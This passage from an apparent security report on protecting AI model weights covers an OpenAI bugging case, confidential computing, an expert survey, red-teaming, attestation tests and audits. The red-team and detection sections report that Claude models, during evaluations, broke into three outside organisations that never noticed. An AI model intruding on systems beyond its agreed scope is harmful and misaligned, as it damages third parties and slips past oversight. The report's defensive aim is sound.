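In the other case, prosecutors allege that an OpenAI engineer hid an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room around 28 September. Staff found it on 30 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Charged Over Alleged Hidden Recording Device* (2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press it had used its own models to study the device and identify who had planted it. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), which carries the AP's report, adds that OpenAI then put a camera in the room. The FBI says the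 camera recorded the engineer checking behind the television. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

OpenAI said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026) reports that he pleaded not guilty on 6 November to one charge of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. Later that month, a judge ruled that he could leave jail on a $1 million bond. Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026) quotes a defence motion that says prosecutors had found no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors responded that the defence was wrong to assume the investigation was complete.

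None of the three tools would stop a hidden microphone from recording a conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to steal research ideas. Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people, rooms or documents hold a complete idea. Searching meeting rooms and limiting who can enter them also help. At OpenAI, AI models were useful only after someone had found the device. It isn't clear what led staff to look behind the television, so finding it in two days may have been partly luck.

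### What developers have committed to and shown

Anthropic has described its recent work in the most detail. Besides the measures already mentioned, it automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect, and uses its own models to look for weaknesses in the isolated environments where it trains and tests AI. But its August post doesn't give the number of accounts that can still reach the weights or the time it takes to detect an intruder, so outsiders can't tell from it how much harder the weights have become to steal.

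Gekker and colleagues write that Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for confidential computing to protect the highest-risk models. But in 2025 Nevo criticised Google for planning only SL2 protection for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. SL2 isn't designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the framework or to different levels of risk.

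OpenAI proposed confidential computing for accelerators in 2024. But Nevo found that the company's 2025 safety framework didn't commit to any specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft and OpenAI are working on confidential computing systems for serving models on Azure, and that Amazon and Anthropic are doing the same on AWS. Gekker and colleagues don't say how much of either developer's traffic these systems handle. A customer or regulator would need that figure, because a developer can truthfully say it uses confidential computing even if only a small share of its servers do.

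### The 2026 expert survey

In Gekker and colleagues' survey, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of 68 possible AI security projects. Production-ready confidential computing came fourth, behind a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage, government sharing of threat intelligence with developers, and rules for what AI agents may do. The experts mostly agreed about confidential computing's importance, with a standard deviation of 0.52 on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.89 across all projects.

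The exact rank means little, though. Before averaging, the researchers converted the ratings from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so the result depends mostly on how many people gave a 5. Confidential computing's score of 42.73 implies that only 11 people rated it, with four giving it a 5 and seven a 4. If one of those seven had given it a 5 instead, it would have scored 50.9 and come first, ahead of the deterrence strategy's 46.89.

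Confidential computing also had the lowest cost-effectiveness score, 0.02, among the 20 projects with published scores. The formula was:

cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

Seven other experts estimated the effort, and the researchers counted the existing projects. A project therefore scores poorly if it is difficult or if many groups are already working on it. The score estimates the value of starting one more project, so it shouldn't discourage Larch from using confidential computing already on the market.

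Methods for auditing AI companies scored much better, with 36.83 for importance and 1.74 for cost-effectiveness, the second-highest of the 20. Specifications for elite red-team exercises were third at 1.27. Three of the researchers work for Irregular, which sells both services and could profit from the recommendations. The paper discloses this, and independent reviewers checked it for bias.

### Red-team exercises

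In a red-team exercise, testers attack a system as a real intruder would. Larch could have them try to steal a file of dummy weights as large as its real model. Some exercises should start with an ordinary employee's login, because many real attacks start that way. The people who respond to alarms shouldn't know about the exercise, or it won't show how they behave on a normal day.

The result of a security test depends on who does the testing and what they are allowed to do. Gekker and colleagues say that commercial teams can imitate crime syndicates and some state agencies, but that none can fully imitate the most capable states. Nevo therefore proposes quarterly exercises led by US security and intelligence agencies, using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' logins. A company can make its defences look strong by hiring a small team for a week or by forbidding the most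 effective methods, so a report that the testers failed is useful only if it also states their time, budget, starting access and restrictions.

Even a demanding programme produces few results. Suppose Larch runs four equally difficult exercises in a year and the testers fail every time. If the exercises are independent, the 95% upper limit on the chance that such an attack would succeed is still about 53%. The weaknesses testers find along the way are therefore more informative than the number of failed attacks. Gekker and colleagues suggest deadlines for fixing them, such as two weeks for an urgent problem and four for a serious one, followed by a retest to confirm that the fix works.

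Tests can also cause harm. The Deep View identifies Irregular as the partner in the evaluations in which Claude models broke into three outside organisations. Before each exercise, Larch should verify that testers, human or AI, can reach only the systems it has agreed to let them attack.

### Deliberate attestation failures

Larch can test key release more often and more cheaply than it can run a red-team exercise. It can request a dummy key from the KMS using a loader with one changed byte, a server with outdated firmware, a processor that isn't on the approved list, or a virtual machine that presents another computer's GPU report. Each request should fail, and the right person should receive an alarm within a set time, because without one an intruder could keep trying indefinitely.

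The tests should also include an unmodified server, which must get the key. Otherwise, a broken KMS that refuses every request would pass. Larch should run the tests against the KMS it uses for its real models, with a dummy key, because a separate test system may have different settings.

These tests cover only failures that someone thought of, and they don't cover a report forged with a stolen signing key. Larch can test part of its defence against such a report by sending a valid request from a server with no scheduled job. Passing that test would show the comparison with the scheduler works, but not that the hardware is safe from physical attack.

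### Time to detection

Time to detection is how long defenders take to notice an intrusion after it starts. It is useful only when compared with the time a theft would take. An average of two hours is excellent if a limit on outbound data makes the theft take 13 days, but far too slow if an attacker can transfer the compressed weights out in two minutes.

The average detection time can look good because it leaves out intrusions that nobody noticed. Suppose testers carry out ten mock thefts. The security team notices six, after 1, 1, 2, 2, 5 and 9 hours, and never notices the other four. The median for the six is two hours, but the median for all ten is seven. The problem is worse with real intrusions, because the defenders don't know how many they have missed. The Deep View reports that the three organisations that Claude models broke into didn't detect the intrusions. The break-ins wouldn't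 have appeared in their statistics if Anthropic hadn't found them.

Larch should also measure the time until someone blocks the intruder, because a detector may raise an alarm within minutes only for an analyst to dismiss it. Anthropic found this problem in a different kind of monitoring, where automated checks flagged flawed training environments and human reviewers wrongly dismissed some of the flags as false positives. Reporting the number of false alarms as well would show whether the team had achieved a fast time by raising alarms about everything.

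### Independent audits

An auditor can check things that a short attack may not reveal, such as who can edit the KMS policy, whether old measurements remain approved, and whether the team fixed the last set of problems. The auditor should test these directly. For example, one administrator can try to make a change alone, because a written rule that two people must approve each change is weak evidence that the system enforces it.

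Certificates can mislead customers who don't know what the auditor examined. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* describes a chain of breaches at other companies that preceded the unauthorised access. One breach, at the AI software supplier LiteLLM, allegedly happened because of fake security credentials from Delve, one of LiteLLM's suppliers. If the allegation is true, a customer who relied on those credentials would have been worse off than one who had no credentials to rely on and asked questions.

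Auditors also need independence from the company that pays them. Gekker and colleagues suggest changing auditors regularly and not letting the same firm both advise a company and audit it. They also point to nuclear power, where at least two government inspectors work full-time at each US reactor site. Nobody has yet shown that AI companies with better audit results have fewer security incidents, or that two auditors would reach the same conclusion about the same company. Larch could test whether auditors agree by hiring two firms to examine the same system separately. If each found serious problems that the other missed, there would probably be more that neither had found.
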